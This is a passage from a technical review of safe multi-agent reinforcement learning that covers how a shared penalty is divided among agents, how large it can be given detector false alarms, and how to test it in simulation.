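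*SafeDiSTL* divides the team's penalty among the agents according to how strongly each agent's action affected the violation. To set that penalty, it measures how far the package intrudes into a safety margin around the obstacle and counts only the amount by which this exceeds the worst earlier intrusion in the episode. If the package intrudes by 2 centimetres, then 5, then 4, the penalties are 2, 3 and 0, which add up to the worst intrusion.

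The method then calculates zᵢ, the amount by which a smoothed measure of the violation would change if agent i changed its action slightly. To do this, it traces the effect of the action through the simulator's equations for the rest of the episode. With N agents and a new charge of Δc, agent i pays

cᵢ = N × Δc × zᵢ / (z₁ + … + z_N)

If three robots would each receive a penalty of 3, dividing the total in proportion to their sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 gives them penalties of 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which still average 3. The Lagrange multiplier depends on the undivided violation, so the limit for the team as a whole stays the same.

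The researchers trained each method with six random seeds and tested it from 500 starting positions per seed. The table shows results with one obstacle. MAPPO has no safety limit. Both equal-split teams measured violations as SafeDiSTL does but divided the penalty equally.

| Method | Reached the goal | Kept the package clear | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
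| Equal split | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| Equal split, different multiplier updates | 8.4% | 75.3% | 5.6% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

The equal-split teams kept the package clear in about three quarters of the tests but hardly ever delivered it. They are the fairest comparison because MAPPO-Lagrangian also differed in using separate networks for the robots and in how it measured violations. The result suggests that splitting blame equally, rather than the safety limit itself, stopped the robots from doing the task.

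With two obstacles, SafeDiSTL teams delivered the package safely in 16.2% of tests, compared with 2.5% for MAPPO and 4.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, SafeDiSTL's rate was 3.5%, compared with 1.0% for MAPPO and 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its lead was small relative to the variation between seeds. In this hardest version, SafeDiSTL teams kept the package clear of obstacles in only 17.4% of tests. Equal-split teams did so in 62–71%, because they rarely got it to the goal.

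In a second task, four robots had to pass through gaps between obstacles while staying within communication range of each other. SafeDiSTL teams reached the goal without losing contact in 43.9% of tests, compared with 32.8% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and between 0.4% and 12.0% for four versions of the equal split.

An equal split did slightly better in a third task, where six traffic regions sent vehicles through a shared centre that could become overloaded. Compared with MAPPO, SafeDiSTL completed 71.4% as many trips and overloaded the centre for 0.3% as long. The best equal-split version completed 78.6% as many trips and overloaded it for 0.5% as long. A likely reason is that every region can relieve the centre in the same way, by letting fewer vehicles in. An equal split may therefore be good enough when all agents need to make the same correction, but they need individual penalties when their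 corrections must differ.

SafeDiSTL measures the size of an agent's influence but not its direction, so a robot that is already pushing the package away from the obstacle as hard as it can may still receive the largest penalty. The method also needs either a simulator whose equations it can differentiate or many extra simulator runs to estimate the sensitivities.

### Blame for avoidable risk

Penalizing whichever agent is in danger can penalize the wrong one. When a car cuts in, the car behind it faces the higher risk, so that car would receive the penalty and learn to avoid slip roads, while the car that cut in would not learn to stop cutting in.

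Teng and colleagues instead hold each car responsible for avoidable risk. Their method predicts how other vehicles would respond to each action the car could take, and averages the worst quarter of the predicted outcomes to estimate the action's risk. The car is responsible for any risk its action adds compared with a more cautious version of its own policy. When training has to reduce the risk, it sets each car's target according to how much that car can improve in one update.

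The researchers also trained cars that shared responsibility equally. The table shows averages over three seeds, with 100 test episodes each. An episode succeeded if all the cars on the slip road merged and no car crashed.

| Traffic | Responsibility | Success | Crashes | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | By avoidable risk | 88.0% | 2.0% | 24.9 m/s |
| | Equal | 59.3% | 7.0% | 16.2 m/s |
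| Medium | By avoidable risk | 50.7% | 2.7% | 22.8 m/s |
| | Equal | 49.7% | 5.3% | 16.7 m/s |
| Dense | By avoidable risk | 31.0% | 4.7% | 22.0 m/s |
| | Equal | 13.0% | 6.7% | 13.9 m/s |

Equal responsibility made traffic much slower at every density without making it safer. In dense traffic, 80% of episodes with equal responsibility ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge, so a designer who looked only at crashes would have missed most of the failures. Even with the better method, 64% of episodes ended this way.

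Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, base blame on how much each agent could have lowered the joint penalty by itself. Leaving out a tiny constant, their formula is

bᵢ = ½ (R\* + R − Rᵢ)

Bᵢ = R × bᵢ / (sum of all agents' b)

Here R is the current penalty, Rᵢ is the lowest penalty agent i could have achieved, R\* is the highest possible penalty and Bᵢ is the penalty agent i receives. Suppose R is 6 and R\* is 10. One robot could have cut the penalty to 2, and the other could not have changed it. The first receives a penalty of 3.5 and the second receives 2.5, so the formula reduces the penalty for a robot that could not have helped but does not remove it.

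In a test with two real robots, a newer way of assigning blame cut the share of harmful states from 40.3% to 10.3%, while an older one left it at 38.9%. The robots put their own tasks first and reduced side effects only as far as those tasks allowed, so they could not respond to the penalty by giving up. This priority may be acceptable when the harm is a blocked corridor, but not when someone could be injured. The robots also had separate tasks, so the test does not show whether assigning blame this way preserves joint work.

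Measures that consider one agent at a time can miss shared responsibility. If two robots must both pull to save a falling crate and neither does, each appears blameless because it could not have saved the crate alone. *Who is Responsible?* (2024) avoids this by calculating which groups of agents could have prevented a violation by acting differently.

### How large the penalty can be

A penalty has to be large enough to deter unsafe actions but small enough that agents early in training keep trying to work together. These requirements can conflict when a detector mistakes safe joint attempts for unsafe ones.

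The following example uses invented numbers. An unsafe shortcut gains an agent 3 points. A safe joint attempt gains 10 if the partner joins and nothing otherwise, and an untrained partner joins with probability 1/6. Doing neither earns 0. The detector catches every shortcut but also wrongly flags a share f of joint attempts. With a penalty P, the shortcut earns 3 − P, so P must exceed 3. A joint attempt earns 10/6 − fP on average, so it is worthwhile only if

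P < (10/6) / f

If f is 0.2, the upper limit is about 8.3, and any penalty between 3 and 8.3 works. If f is 0.6, the upper limit is 2.8, which is below the lower limit of 3, so no fixed penalty works. A compromise penalty of 2.9 would make matters worse, because joint attempts would lose 0.07 points on average while the shortcut would still gain 0.1, so the agent would learn to take the shortcut.

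The next table shows how the upper limit changes as partners become more reliable.

| Chance that the partner joins | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 9/10 | 180 | 45 | 15 |

A penalty that is unworkable for beginners may therefore suit a trained team. If failures during practice harm nobody, the designer can let agents practise before phasing in the penalty, as in the maze experiment. If those failures could cause harm, the detector has to improve. Missed shortcuts also narrow the range of workable penalties by raising the minimum: a detector that catches only half of them requires a penalty above 6.

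Real detectors can have error rates in this range. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) describes a cost function that a language model wrote for a pushing task, which flagged 40% of safe samples. The researchers asked the model to revise it, aiming for 10–30% because they wanted some extra caution. In the invented example, a 40% rate would limit penalties for beginners to between 3 and 4.2, while a 10% rate would allow penalties up to 16.7.

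Designers need to check whether a reported error rate is a share of alarms or of safe attempts. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that 39.4–57.9% of the alarms from safety monitors for language-model agents were false. Suppose a detector raises 200 alarms, half of them false. Then f, the share of safe attempts that are flagged, is 11% if there were 900 safe attempts and 67% if there were 150. The monitors also gave similar scores to true and false alarms, so a stricter threshold would not have separated them. Language-model agents can sometimes do without a penalty, since feedback about what went wrong reduced harmful help without making agents less helpful.

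Experiments can find the range of penalty weights that work. In Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft battle, a weight of 1 on the safety cost worked and a weight of 5 did not. On their two-legged robot, the cost was at least 400 per episode without a penalty. With a fixed weight of 1, all six runs kept the cost within a limit of 5 and earned about as much reward as runs with an adjustable weight, which exceeded that limit. If reward and cost vary by similar amounts, 1 is a sensible first weight to try.

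*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple rule for choosing a penalty weight. The researchers tried eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 and chose the largest one that, like every smaller weight they tried, kept the average return above 75% of its value without a penalty. No weight qualified in one task, steering a simulated car. If a team gains from unsafe shortcuts, 75% of its return without a penalty may be more than any safe team can achieve. In that case, the designer should compare the return with the best return a safe team can achieve.

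With an adjustable weight, the designer still chooses the limit and the starting weight. According to *CSPO*, a high starting weight in a common single-agent method often produced overcautious policies, and a low one could lead to long periods of violations. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a single agent became more cautious as the researchers tightened the limit, and at the strictest setting it learned not to move.

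### Testing a penalty before deployment

Designers can test a penalty in a simulator by training separate teams under different conditions.

| Training runs | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hazard present, no penalty | Measure the original harm and the number of joint attempts |
| Hazard fenced off, no penalty | Measure what a safe team can achieve |
| Penalty from the start | Test the proposed design |
| Penalty added to a trained team | Find out whether the penalty breaks existing coordination |
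| Penalty on randomly chosen joint attempts | Find out whether the detector's judgement helps |
| Penalty divided in another way | Find out whether blame falls on the wrong agents |

As with the delivery robots, the designer should train the teams in the second and third rows both with and without messages. In the runs with random penalties, a program penalises joint attempts at random, at the same rate as the detector flags them. If the teams in these runs do as well as teams with the real detector and have no more accidents, then penalising the attempts the detector flags works no better than penalising attempts at random.

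The accident count should come from a record independent of the detector, because otherwise the results will omit any accident the detector misses. The designer should also record joint attempts, success rates and the worst tenth of episodes. Ten or more seeds per condition would show how often training fails. Measuring rare accidents requires many test episodes. A team with no accidents in 300 independent episodes could still have a true accident rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

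Total accidents can fall just because agents make fewer attempts. Suppose a team without a penalty makes 100 joint attempts and has 10 accidents, while a team with the penalty makes 20 attempts and has 2. Accidents are down 80%, but the rate is still one for every ten attempts. If the fenced-off runs show that a team can do the task safely, the designer should reject this version of the penalty and change what it applies to, which agents receive it or how large it is. If the teams in the fenced-off runs also fail, the penalty may not be the cause, and the designer first has to find out whether the task can be done safely at all.
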